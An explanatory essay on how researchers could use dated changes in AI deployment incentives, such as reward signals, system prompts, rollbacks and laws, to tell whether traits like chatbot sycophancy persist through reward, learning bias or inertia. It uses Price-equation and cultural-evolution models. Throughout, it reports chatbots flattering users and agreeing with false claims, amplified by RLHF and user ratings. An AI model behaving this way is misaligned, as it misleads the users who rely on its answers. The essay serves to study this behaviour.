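# Using changes in deployment incentives to test why AI traits persist

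## Traits, incentives and learning biases in AI models

A trait is a measurable tendency in an AI model's outputs, such as writing long answers to short questions or overusing a particular word. One much-studied trait of chatbots built on large language models is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, by flattering them or agreeing with false claims. The frequency of a trait is usually the share of outputs that show it. For a whole market, it can also mean the share of models that show it, weighted by how much people use each one.

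Suppose a developer finds that its chatbot flatters users. In the next round of training, the developer stops rewarding flattery, and some months later it releases a new model, which may or may not flatter less.

If flattery falls after incentives change, the reward may have been sustaining it. But developers rarely change one thing at a time, and the new model may also have different training data or standing instructions. The average answer can also become less flattering without any change to the model, if users move from a chatty setting to a terse one (a composition effect).

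Flattery may persist after a developer removes a reward for it because another reward still favours it, because the new model picked up the old model's tone by training on its answers, or because the data and training method tend to produce flattery with or without a reward. This last tendency is a learning bias. It can cause regeneration, in which a trait returns after the developer has trained it out, even though nothing rewards it and the model hasn't copied it. Each cause needs a different remedy. The developer has to remove a remaining reward or clean old answers out of the training data, but has to counteract a learning bias in every new model for as long as the data and method stay the same. A company that misidentifies the cause could spend a lot on cleaning data and see no change.

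### How developers make a chat model

Developers first collect and clean a huge body of text. In pretraining, a neural network processes billions or trillions of examples, and the training procedure adjusts its weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to improve its predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Lambert's textbook on the later stages of training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives an example with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". One strong base model names George W. Bush and then moves on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar, while a model that has been through the later stages answers in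 two plain sentences.

The later stages are called post-training. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the base model to imitate, word by word, good answers written by people or by existing models.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates each answer as a whole, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. For maths and code, a program can often check the result. No such program exists for qualities like good manners, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks. Its predictions become the scores. Lambert stresses that the reward model is only a proxy for what users want. If training optimizes the score hard enough,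 the score keeps rising while the actual quality of the answers peaks and then falls.

A commercial model is usually trained on several reward signals at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer, and explains that the balance between these signals shapes how the model behaves. So flattery seldom has its own reward that developers could remove. More often, a reward for something else, such as being liked, also favours flattery.

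Reinforcement learning also leaves much of a model's behaviour unchanged. Most developers who use RLHF add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. Lambert also reports experiments in which reinforcement learning settled on solutions closer to the starting model than supervised fine-tuning did. A habit that the new reward neither encourages nor discourages therefore has a fair chance of persisting.

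It is harder to say how much of a habit comes from the base model. Lambert has described post-training as drawing out what the base model already contains. He now expects that description to hold mainly for light post-training, because frontier developers use far more computing power in the later stages than they once did.

Before release, the developer puts the model inside a product, along with filters, search tools and a system prompt, which contains instructions that the product places before every conversation. The model can keep changing after release. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, in roughly its first year. Each update involved new post-training, but the model kept the same name.

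### How traits pass from one model to the next

A series of models that share weights, training data or outputs forms a lineage, and a trait can travel along any of these links.

Because repeating pretraining is expensive, developers often start a new version from an existing model's weights, and the new version inherits that model's habits. Lambert notes that models that have been through RLHF can be much harder to change than base models, and that a developer who wants to remove needless refusals, for example, often does best to restart post-training from the base model.

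Developers also train new models on text that older models wrote. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the loop this can create. A reward favours a playful style, and some of the favoured answers happen to contain a verbal tic. The tic becomes more common in the model's outputs, and the developer then uses those outputs as fine-tuning examples. The tic can then spread without further reward.

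Distillation is the same practice with a stronger "teacher" model and a "student" trained to imitate it. Lambert says makers of open models commonly train on the outputs of other companies' closed commercial models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 teacher examples. A student can therefore show a trait that its own developer never rewarded. Developers do filter the teacher's answers first, which may remove habits that the filter penalises, but a filter for wrong answers won't remove a flattering tone.

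Preference data also spreads between developers. Lambert credits UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons judged by language models instead of people, with starting a wave of open models. Two teams that train on the same comparisons push their models towards the same preferences, even if neither team has used answers from the other's model.

Editing the system prompt is the quickest way to change a model's behavior, but also the shallowest, because it leaves the weights unchanged. Anyone who has the prompt can use it with another model, and a developer can change it overnight, as OpenAI did in April 2025 just before it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o. A trait that only the prompt suppresses can return as soon as someone deletes the prompt.

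### Where the incentives act

Law affects model training at an early stage, and mostly indirectly. Copyright and privacy rules affect which text developers keep, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that regulations on cross-border contracts can affect the labelling work. Any effect of such rules on flattery would also be indirect.

Hired raters influence sycophancy much more directly. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, following detailed written instructions. These instructions tend not to prevent sycophancy because it reflects how people judge answers, which the people who write the criteria may not think to cover. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier work on human preference data in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views.

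The reward model learns from raters' picks, and training can then amplify any slant in them. Some kinds of sycophancy get stronger after RLHF, according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), but it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the optimisation algorithm or the two together drive the increase. This matters when testing the effect of new raters, because better comparisons might correct the reward model but would leave the algorithm unchanged.

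OpenAI has used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. It also looks at such ratings when it tests a finished candidate model on a small group of users to decide whether to release it. A developer could therefore stop using the ratings in training but still release whichever candidate users like best, which would preserve much of the incentive it believes it has removed.

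When developers decide which model to release, they choose among finished candidates without changing them. Buyers make a similar choice on a larger scale, and so do visitors to leaderboards such as Arena, who compare answers from anonymous models. Developers can also train the next model to do better on these results, which turns a choice between models into a reward within training. Lambert points out that outsiders don't know how much a company can gain on Arena by adjusting a model's personality.

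Buyers choose whole models, though, so a trait can become less common for reasons unrelated to it. According to Lambert, GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, largely failed as a consumer product because it was too large to serve to millions of people. When users don't adopt such a model, its verbal habits become less common too, whether or not anyone disliked them.

### Selection, attraction and inertia

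In research on how human customs spread, selection is a change in a trait's frequency that happens because people copy, keep or use variants with the trait more than variants without it. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* gives arrowheads as an example. Makers vary the shape a little, on purpose or by accident, learners copy the successful makers, and the design improves over generations.

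Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, argue that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on someone's behalf) also meet the conditions for selection. Agents differ in base model and prompt, they pass behaviour on to later models or to other agents, and users and companies favour the ones that do their job better.

Cultural attraction doesn't require such favouring. In *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (2014), Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber describe a student who corrects a lecturer's misspelling while copying it from the board. Nobody has compared the students' notebooks and thrown out the ones with mistakes. The student changes the word while copying it, and any other student who knew the correct spelling would change it in the same direction.

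*If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* describes an experiment by Mesoudi and Whiten that found the same kind of change. Participants in a chain each recalled the previous person's description of an everyday event, such as a visit to a restaurant. Along the chain, they replaced small actions like opening the door and taking a seat with the statement that the man went to a restaurant, which was not in the original. Participants made this sort of change independently of one another.

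Attraction here means change that occurs when copying alters a trait in a consistent direction. Random copying errors don't count, because they have no favoured direction. If student models were consistently more agreeable than the answers their teachers supplied, with no reward for agreement, that would be attraction, probably caused by a learning bias. Claidière and colleagues use the word more broadly and treat selection as a special case of attraction. The narrow sense is more useful for a test because it separates the effect of people's choices from the effect of copying.

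A trait can persist through inertia, which means it keeps being copied although nobody prefers it and nothing in the learners' own knowledge produces it. A misspelling on the board would persist this way if every student in a lecture hall copied it exactly. A chatbot's verbal tic could also persist through inertia if a developer used the same fine-tuning examples for each release. Removing the tic from those examples and training afresh should then be enough to get rid of it.

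Most traits probably have a mixture of causes. *What are cultural attractors?* describes a consensus that faithful copying and transformation both play a part in human culture, but maintains that the two are distinct. An experiment by Vallinder and Hughes suggests how such causes might combine in AI. Twelve agents played a game in which they could give resources to one another. The six richest survived, six newcomers saw the survivors' strategies before forming their own, and the process ran for ten generations. Under the same selection rule, agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate, while those built on GPT-4o grew more distrustful. Differences between the base models seem to explain part of that gap, although separate runs with the same model also diverged, depending on the agents' starting strategies.

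### Natural experiments

The cleanest way to separate these explanations would be to train the same model twice, with and without the reward. Researchers can do that with small models, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The public also knows little about how companies train their most advanced models.

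However, outsiders can watch for an incentive shift, which is a datable change in what users, markets, leaderboards, developers or laws reward or penalise. Such a shift can serve as a natural experiment, a change that researchers did not set up but whose effect they can estimate with a comparison. Suppose one town starts charging for parking at its station and a neighbouring town doesn't. If bus travel rises in the first town and stays flat in the second, the charge is a plausible cause. If it rises equally in both, the weather or the price of petrol looks more likely.

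Selection, attraction and inertia can leave different patterns after incentives shift, and researchers can use formal models to specify them, but an unrelated change at the same time can produce any of these patterns. A chatbot whose incentives shifted might therefore be compared with a model whose rewards stayed the same over the same months. Causes are also harder to identify when a company combines several changes in one release. OpenAI describes testing many small adjustments to training separately and then combining them into a single update. The company can look back at the separate tests, but an outside researcher can't tell from the release date alone which adjustment changed the model's behavior.

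## What each explanation predicts when a reward changes

Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated three explanations for why a community's songs might get simpler with every generation of singers. Each simulation ran for 20 generations of 1,000 singers, and each new singer learned from five singers of the previous generation. The first simulated the obvious explanation, that people like simple songs. Singers with simpler songs attracted more learners, who on average reproduced what they had heard. In the second, learners picked their teachers at random but forgot a few notes and replaced them with something more predictable. In the third, virtuosos with complicated songs attracted more learners because they had prestige, but the learners simplified the songs enough to outweigh this advantage. The average song became simpler in all three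 simulations, and the curves look almost identical.

The share of flattering answers across a market of chatbots could fall for any of three reasons. Users may switch to models that flatter less. Each new model may flatter less than the one it replaces, whatever users prefer. Or users may like flattery and keep switching to models that flatter more, while retraining reduces the share faster than their choices raise it. A graph of the share over time would look much the same in each case.

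Experiments with people suggest the same. Nettle compares two of them. In one, the public chose among computer-generated tunes, which allowed selection but no biased copying. In the other, participants passed material along a chain, which allowed biased copying but no selection. In both, the music moved steadily towards features that recur in human musical traditions. Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, makes the same point with a differently built simulation and gives an example of the mistake Nettle warns against. A study of language had attributed the spread of regular past-tense verbs to selection, although its data showed only that they had become more common.

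### Splitting a change into two parts

Nettle could tell the simulations apart because the computer had recorded who learned from whom. With such records, a researcher can use the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, to split any change in a population's average into a selection part and a transmission part:

W × ΔZ = cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

For a market of chatbots, z is the share of one model's answers that show the trait, and ΔZ is the change in the average of z across the market, weighted by use. A singer's fitness, w, is the number of learners the singer influences. A chatbot's fitness can be its later share of use divided by its earlier share, so a model that doubles its share has a fitness of 2. W is the average fitness, which equals 1 here because shares always add up to 1.

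The covariance, cov(w, z), is the selection term. It is positive if models with more of the trait tend to gain users, negative if they tend to lose them, and zero if the trait is uncorrelated with gaining or losing users. E(w × Δz) is the transmission term, where Δz is the change in a model's trait rate from its earlier version to its later one. E averages across models, weighting each by its earlier share of use. Multiplying by w converts that weight to the model's later share, so models that gained users count for more.

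Three invented models show how the split works:

| | Share of use, before | Share of use, after | Trait rate, before | Trait rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Model 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Model 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The average trait rate starts at 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.41 and ends at 0.30, a fall of 0.11. If users had moved but Model 1 had stayed the same, the average would have ended at 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.33. The selection term is therefore 0.33 − 0.41 = −0.08. The covariance, calculated with fitnesses of 0.6, 1.33 and 1.5, gives the same number. The remaining 0.03 of the fall comes from the change inside Model 1, whose trait rate fell by 0.1 and whose final share was 0.3 (0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03).

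The size of each part depends on which shares are used as weights. With Model 1's earlier share of 0.5, the change inside it would account for 0.05 of the fall and the movement of users for 0.06. This form of the Price equation uses the later shares, so anyone comparing two published splits has to check that both use later shares.

The 0.08 change is a composition effect, since it would have happened even if no model had changed. It would also be the same size if users had left Model 1 because it was slow. Nettle treats any non-zero covariance between trait and fitness as selection on the trait. In the stricter sense used here, variants have to gain or lose users because of the trait, so a researcher would have to rule out speed, price and every other difference between the models before calling the change selection on the trait.

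The transmission term can be negative for a common trait even without any learning bias against it. Gong, Shuai and colleagues (2012), in *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics*, simulated 100 speakers who exchanged two variants of a linguistic form. Hearers stored two copies of the favoured variant each time they heard it, but only one copy of the other. In some runs, each stored copy of either variant also had a 2% chance of turning into the other. The transmission term was consistently negative in those runs because, once most copies were of the favoured variant, most of these changes turned it into the other one. Mesoudi adds that the term reflects transformation alone only if selection is very weak and doesn't depend on how common the trait is. Otherwise a change in the environment, for example, can affect it too.

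Even a perfect split describes only what has already happened. The equation is true by definition, and as Nettle points out, the covariance and the transmission term may both change in the next generation. To predict what happens after a developer withdraws a reward, a researcher has to add assumptions about how choosing and copying work.

### A small model of reward and copying

A simple model has two types of variant, one with the trait and one without. A variant could be a candidate model or a text in a training set, and a generation is one round of choosing and copying. The share of variants with the trait is p.

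Choosing comes first. A variant with the trait counts 1 + s times as much as a variant without it. If s is 0.5, the trait brings a 50% advantage. If s is 0, there is no reward, and a negative s is a penalty. After choosing, the share is

p' = p(1 + s) / (1 + sp)

where 1 + sp is the total weight of all variants, p(1 + s) + (1 − p).

Copying then changes some of the chosen variants. A copy of a variant with the trait loses it with probability v, and a copy of a variant without the trait gains it with probability u:

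p'' = (1 − v)p' + u(1 − p')

A learning bias towards the trait means u is much larger than v. For flattery, the data and training method would often turn a plain-spoken variant into a flattering one and seldom do the reverse.

With no reward, p' equals p, and the two steps reduce to

p'' = u + (1 − u − v)p

The share stops changing when p'' = p, which happens at p* = u/(u + v). Subtracting this resting point from both sides gives

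p'' − p* = (1 − u − v)(p − p*)

so each generation multiplies the remaining distance to the resting point by 1 − u − v. The ratio of u to v determines where the trait ends up, and their sum determines how quickly it gets there.

Suppose three invented traits each start with a share near 0.77. Trait A depends on a reward (s = 0.5, u = 0.02, v = 0.08). In every generation, choosing raises its share from 0.77 to 0.84, and copying lowers it back to 0.77. Trait B has no reward but a strong learning bias (s = 0, u = 0.35, v = 0.10), which holds its share at 0.78. Trait C has neither (s = 0, u = v = 0.001), and is common now only because it was common before and copying hardly ever alters it. As long as nothing changes, an observer who sees only the shares can't tell the three traits apart.

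When the developer withdraws every reward, A falls to 0.71 after one generation, 0.54 after five and 0.40 after ten, and continues toward an equilibrium of 0.20. B and C do not change, because no reward was maintaining them.

Now suppose the developer instead trains each trait down to a share of 0.10 and then stops rewarding or penalizing it. Over the next three generations, B's share rises to about 0.4, then 0.57, then 0.67. This rise comes entirely from copies that gain the trait, since faithful copying alone can't raise a share. After the same three generations, A has reached only 0.13, and C is still at 0.10.

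| | Trait A: rewarded | Trait B: regenerated | Trait C: inert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting share | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Five generations after all rewards end | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Three generations after a push down to 0.10, with no reward | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Eventual share with no reward | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.50, after a thousand generations or more |

A trait that persists after its reward ends could be like B or like C, so persistence alone doesn't show a learning bias. To tell the two apart, someone has to reduce the trait and see what happens, which researchers can do deliberately with small models in a laboratory.

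Researchers have to keep the reward off while they observe A. If A is still rewarded after they push it down to 0.10, it climbs back to 0.27 in three generations, and a researcher who didn't know about the reward could mistake this for regeneration.

The shape of the recovery may help distinguish a reward from a learning bias. With its reward on, A gains 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07 in successive generations, while B gains 0.31, 0.17 and 0.09. A reward multiplies the variants that already have the trait, so it starts slowly when there are few of them. A learning bias converts variants that lack the trait, so it starts quickly when there are many of them. *Culture without copying or selection* (Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2021) found a related difference in simulations that started far from equilibrium. Under selection with small random copying errors, the population moved towards equilibrium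 in small steps. Under biased transformation, it moved most of the way at once and then settled. Selection also worked faster in larger populations, but population size made no difference to biased transformation. An effect of population size would be difficult to check with the handful of models that a company releases.

Acerbi and colleagues also found a limit to inertia. When they combined near-faithful copying with random choice, the population looked stable over short periods, but its average drifted over thousands of steps. The formulas above leave out chance, but in a population of only a dozen models, C's share could change quite a lot if two of them happened to disappear. Inertia therefore predicts no consistent trend in C's share, but not necessarily a constant share.

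### Traits with mixed causes

Real traits are unlikely to fit one column of the table. A trait with s = 0.5 and u = v = 0.1 also starts near 0.76. Five generations after the reward ends, it has fallen to 0.59, close to A's 0.54, and noisy measurements would make the two hard to distinguish. But this trait will level off at 0.50, because copying is as likely to add it as to remove it, while A will level off at 0.20. To tell them apart, someone would have to wait to see where the decline stops, or push the trait down to 0.10, after which it would recover to about 0.30 in three generations, compared with 0.13 for A.

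A decline can also stop early because the developer removed only part of the reward. If s for trait A drops from 0.5 to 0.25, A settles at 0.64, and a learning bias isn't needed to explain why so much of it remains. Developers train on several rewards at once, so partial removal is a serious alternative explanation whenever a company announces that it has stopped rewarding something.

A weak learning bias is easy to mistake for inertia. With u = 0.007 and v = 0.002, the resting point is 0.78, the same as for trait B, but a trait pushed down to 0.10 recovers to only 0.12 after three generations. Over a few releases, that is practically the same as trait C. A study that finds no recovery can therefore rule out strong regeneration over the period it covers, but little more.

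The method of pushing a trait down also matters, because the model assumes that the push lowers p without changing u or v. If a developer removes flattery by replacing the data that produced it, the push also lowers u, and the trait may stay down because its cause is gone. A trait that returns only because someone deleted a system prompt doesn't count as regeneration.

Penalties also separate the three traits. If variants with the trait count only half as much as the others (s = −0.5), A eventually falls to 0.04 and C to about 0.002, but B levels off at 0.57. Here a learning bias works against selection, as in Nettle's simulation with the virtuosos. Even if a developer discarded every variant with trait B, 35% of the next generation would have it, because u is 0.35.

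Researchers disagree about how general this is. In *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, Acerbi and Mesoudi describe a model by Henrich and Boyd in which people's ideas about the moon drift towards one of two extremes, that it has intentions or that it is a big rock. If selection favours the rock idea, so that people are even slightly more likely to learn from those who lean towards it, everyone ends up there, however strong the pull of the other extreme. Claidière and Sperber objected that in this model nobody can escape an extreme once they are near it, and that the idea favoured by selection is one of the extremes. When they let people escape by chance, both selection and the pull of the extremes affected the outcome. Acerbi and Mesoudi find the objection intuitively more convincing but think only evidence can settle how strong each force is in a given case. The two-type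 model shares Claidière and Sperber's assumption that escape is possible, since copying can always turn one type into the other.

Something like a real penalty ended in the history of portraits. *Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction*, by Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz, describes a study by Morin of whether sitters look at the viewer or away. People notice direct gaze more readily, but some societies have had norms about how a sitter should look. The paper treats periods when such norms relaxed as the crucial test. In both Renaissance Europe and Korea under the Joseon dynasty, portraits then moved gradually towards direct gaze. We would expect this if a norm had been holding down a trait like B. But Acerbi and Mesoudi note that painters didn't change their habits during their own careers. The change came with new generations of painters, who may have altered what their teachers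 did or may have copied direct-gaze portraits that were already popular. The trend alone therefore doesn't rule out the possibility that selection in favour of direct gaze took over when the norm relaxed.

### When one type produces another

Claidière and colleagues use a more general tool, which they call an evolutionary causal matrix, with a row and a column for every type. The number in row X and column Y is the average number of items of type Y that one item of type X adds at the next step. To get the next generation, one multiplies each row by the current number of items of that row's type, then adds up the numbers in each column.

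Their example is the word "data", which English borrowed from Latin. In an imagined community, at first nearly everyone says "dar-ta", which is close to the Latin, and one speaker in a thousand says "day-ta", which fits English better.

| | Adds "dar-ta" | Adds "day-ta" |
|---|---|---|
| Each "dar-ta" | 5 | 4 |
| Each "day-ta" | 0.1 | 5 |

Each pronunciation is equally good at producing more of itself. But people who hear "dar-ta" often end up saying "day-ta", and the reverse is rare. After 40 steps the community settles at 86% "day-ta" and 14% "dar-ta".

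One "dar-ta" leads to nine later utterances in total, and one "day-ta" leads to 5.1, so "dar-ta" has the higher fitness and the selection term in the Price equation favours it throughout. It still loses, because four of those nine utterances are "day-ta". Once the community has settled, selection still shifts about eight percentage points towards "dar-ta" at every step, and transmission reverses that shift.

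The two-type model is a small matrix of this kind:

| | Adds variants with the trait | Adds variants without it |
|---|---|---|
| Each variant with the trait | (1 + s)(1 − v) | (1 + s)v |
| Each variant without it | u | 1 − u |

In this table a reward scales up the whole top row, while a learning bias moves weight from one column to the other.

A matrix can also contain relations that the two-type model leaves out. Claidière and colleagues give a matrix in which each item adds one more of its own type and removes 0.1 of the other. The more common type drives out the other, much as it would if people conformed to the majority. This is another possible reason for a trait to persist. If developers imitated the most common style on the market, a temporary reward could raise a style's share above half, and the style would keep spreading after the reward ended. Reducing its share to 0.10 would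 then eliminate it, so it would behave differently from a trait supported by a learning bias.

The matrices also define the broad sense of attraction more precisely. For Claidière and colleagues, selection is the special case in which types mostly produce themselves, so the off-diagonal numbers are close to zero. Acerbi and Mesoudi object that this sense includes any directional change, including changes from processes that researchers have long modelled under other names. They prefer the narrow sense, which covers only changes made in copying. Scott-Phillips and colleagues defend the broad sense, partly because the same mental processes can cause both stability and change in human culture, which makes it artificial to attribute the two to separate mechanisms. But they agree that calling something an attractor explains nothing until someone identifies the factors that make copies change toward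 it.

### Whether reinforcement learning is selection

So far the model has treated a reward as selection. One could object that reinforcement learning looks much more like redesign, because the developer deliberately changes one chatbot instead of keeping a population of them and breeding from the best. Researchers who study culture call a similar process guided variation. Individuals improve a trait through their own learning, and others then copy the result without preferring it. Mesoudi mentions reinforcement as one way this learning can happen.

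Whether the objection is right depends on what one counts. Acerbi and Mesoudi discuss an experiment in which participants passed several stories along a chain. Stories about social relations survived largely intact, and the others almost disappeared. A researcher who counts stories will call this selection, because participants kept some stories, dropped others, and altered hardly any. If the researcher counts people instead, it will look like transformation, because the first person in the chain had a mixed collection and the last had mostly social stories. Acerbi and Mesoudi don't think either choice is the correct one.

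The same goes for Model 1 in the earlier example, whose trait rate fell from 0.6 to 0.5. Suppose the trait is flattery and the fall came from reinforcement learning. The model sampled many answers, 60% of them flattering, and training gave each flattering answer two thirds of the weight of a plain one. In the formula for choosing, s is then −1/3, and

p' = 0.6 × (2/3) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5

This is selection if the units are sampled answers, but if the units are whole models, it is a change of −0.1 within Model 1, which belongs in the Price equation's transmission term. A researcher who counts answers would attribute the entire fall of 0.11 to selection, while one who counts models would attribute only 0.08 to it. Gong and colleagues state the general rule that when the units are groups, the transmission term includes selection within the groups as well as copying errors.

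The description in terms of answers is more detailed, but it works best within a single round of training. Acerbi and Mesoudi point out that selection needs existing variants to choose from, whereas guided variation doesn't. If a model never gives a plain answer to some kind of question, the reward can't reinforce one, and the developer would have to introduce one, for instance by fine-tuning on human-written answers.

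Descent is another difficulty, because Nettle argues that fitness makes sense only if one can trace which earlier items influenced which later ones. A new song that is influenced a little by nearly every earlier song effectively has no parents. Chatbot answers are close to this situation. Each training step changes weights that all answers share, so a later answer is influenced by thousands of scored answers, many of them to quite different questions. Descent was more direct in the loop behind OpenAI's goblin habit, where the model was fine-tuned on its own outputs and particular answers became examples for it to imitate.

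Counting whole models avoids this difficulty, since it is often clear which model came from which. But a trait could still follow its incentives without any selection between models. Suppose all developers keep their models and their users, so that s is zero throughout, and train for whatever pays. While flattery pays, their training methods have the same u and v as trait B, 0.35 and 0.10, and flattery stays at 0.78. When it stops paying, they switch to methods with the values of trait A, 0.02 and 0.08. Five generations later, flattery has fallen to 0.54, just as trait A did when it lost its reward.

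A trait that responds to incentives may not be under Darwinian selection. Nettle would reserve the word "Darwinian" for cases in which selection explains much of the change and transmission explains less. To show that for chatbots, a researcher would need records in which variants with the trait declined relative to variants without it, and would have to specify whether the variants were answers or models. Training logs could provide such records for answers, but outsiders rarely see them.

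The imagined developers also complicate the idea of a learning bias, because their training methods act through u and v, as a learning bias does. For human culture, Acerbi and colleagues distinguish guided variation, which they take to lead towards improvement, from biased transformation, which can go in any direction and doesn't require anyone to be learning what works. For AI traits, the prediction depends on whether u and v change with the incentive. If a developer's methods change when the reward does, the trait will decline and stay low. If the trait comes from data and methods that the developer has left in place, it will stay at the same level after the reward changes.

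## Choosing an incentive shift and a comparison

In the two-type model, a reward ends on a known date and nothing else changes. Companies rarely change incentives this cleanly. They rewrite a system prompt, add a test before release, or put an older model back into service, and only some of these changes affect what the next model learns.

### What each kind of shift can change

| Shift | What it changes at first | When weights can respond |
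|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | The model's weights | In the first training run that uses the new signal |
| Release test | Which candidate models reach users | Once the developer trains candidates to pass it |
| System prompt | Outputs only | Only if the new outputs become training data |
| Ranking rule | Which models people try and buy | Once developers train for the new ranking |
| User demand | Which models and settings are in use | Once developers train on ratings or for market share |
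| Law | Access, outputs or weights, depending on how firms comply | When firms comply through training |

Changing the reward signal is the closest match to setting s to zero in the model. A release test leaves the candidates unchanged, at least at first. After its 2025 trouble with sycophancy, OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch. If its staff trained later candidates to pass the sycophancy tests, outsiders would struggle to tell when the tests had begun to work like a reward.

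Changing a system prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour without any learning. In March 2026 OpenAI retired ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, a system prompt that users could select, and goblin mentions dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking's traffic. OpenAI attributes the drop to the retirement, which required no retraining. OpenAI also removed a reward that favoured goblins, filtered its training data and later added an instruction against goblins to a different product. A study of the model's habit of mentioning goblins has to treat these as four separate shifts.

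Laws are the hardest to classify. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 changed who could use the model but not the model itself. *Beyond Code* (2025) used the ban, and its lifting on 28 April, to study how access to ChatGPT affected software developers. China's rules, by contrast, require providers to restrict certain political content. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, point out that a company can put such a restriction in the weights or in the software that serves the model. Copies of the model keep a restriction that is in the weights, while a filter in the serving software applies only to the company's own service. If the weights are public, a researcher can run the model without the company's filters and see which restrictions remain.

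A rollback only restores old weights, but it can easily be mistaken for the end of a reward because the trait falls soon afterwards. When OpenAI brought back an earlier GPT-4o in April 2025, users got a model that had never been through the latest update. Its answers would have been less flattering even if OpenAI had kept every reward in place for its next model. The rollback also undid the whole update, including changes to memory, fresher data and the new signal from users' ratings. It is good evidence that something in the update had raised sycophancy. To find out what happens when training stops rewarding the trait, a researcher needs a model that the developer trained after changing the reward.

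### Dating a shift

A shift in training has at least three dates: the announcement, the start of the next training run and the release of the resulting model. Suppose a developer announces in March that it will stop training on users' ratings. In May it releases a model that was already in training, and 40% of that model's answers are flattering, the same as before. In June it starts a run without the ratings, and in October it releases the resulting model, 25% of whose answers are flattering. Someone who counts both releases as "after" the shift would average them to 32.5% and find a fall of 7.5 points, half the 15-point fall in the October model, which is the only one the shift could have affected.

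OpenAI says that GPT-5.5, for example, started training before the company had found the cause of the goblin mentions, so their presence in that model is weak evidence about whether removing the reward works. Outsiders often know only the announcement and release dates, not when training began. They can leave out the first release after an announcement, or calculate the effect with and without it.

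Changes to system prompts need to be dated much more precisely. In April 2025, OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday and began rolling back the model on Monday, so even daily measurements would barely separate the effects of the two changes.

Developers can also act before a rule takes effect. If a company cut flattery from 44% to 40% to prepare for a new rule, a study that starts from 40% would miss that four-point drop. The baseline should therefore predate the announcement, or the first credible rumour of it.

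Some changes have no public date. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared two tests of GPT-5 through OpenAI's API, one from mid-August and one from early October. On the same 14 prompts, the balance between GPT-5's good and bad behaviours reversed, while GPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same. This makes drift in the measuring instrument a less likely explanation, though 14 prompts is a small sample. Anyone planning to study a shift should first test the models repeatedly to learn how much they change without an announcement.

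### Interrupted time series

Once the date of the shift is settled, the simplest design projects the earlier trend forward and compares it with what happened next. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) illustrate this in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. They used 59 months of data on hospital admissions for acute coronary events. After the ban, admissions were about 11% lower than expected from the earlier trend.

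The regression, in the corrected form from Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini's *Corrigendum* (2020), is

Y = β0 + β1T + β2X + β3(T − T0)X

Y is the outcome at time T, the shift happens at T0, and X is 0 before the shift and 1 after it. β0 is the starting level, β1 is the trend before the shift, β2 is the jump at the shift, and β3 is the change in slope. The original version had T in place of T − T0, so β2 gave the gap between the two trend lines at time zero, which can be far from the jump at the shift if the slope changed.

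The design assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else affected the outcome at the same time. In the smoking example, Italian hospitals had been adopting a new blood test for heart attacks since 2000, which could have changed how many cases they recorded.

Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise researchers to decide, before looking at the outcome, whether they expect a jump or a change of slope, and after what delay. Otherwise, researchers can easily find a pattern that fits random fluctuations. A new system prompt should produce a jump, while ending a reward that was sustaining the trait should change the slope.

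Unlike hospital admissions, the rate of a trait in an unchanged AI model is the same every day apart from sampling noise, so ninety daily measurements add little to the first. For a trait in the weights, the number of time points is closer to the number of releases, which may be five or six. The design works better for outcomes that change daily. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) applied it to an online community for people with AI partners, around the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It measured the sentiment and topics of users' posts, so it can show how people reacted to the new model but doesn't measure the model's own traits.

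### Difference-in-differences

A comparison group helps when other things change at the same time as the incentive. In an invented example, one developer (the exposed one) stops training on users' ratings while another (the unexposed one) continues. Each developer's rate is the share of its models' answers that flatter the user.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed developer | 40% | 25% | −15 points |
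| Unexposed developer | 38% | 33% | −5 points |
| Estimated effect | | | −10 points |

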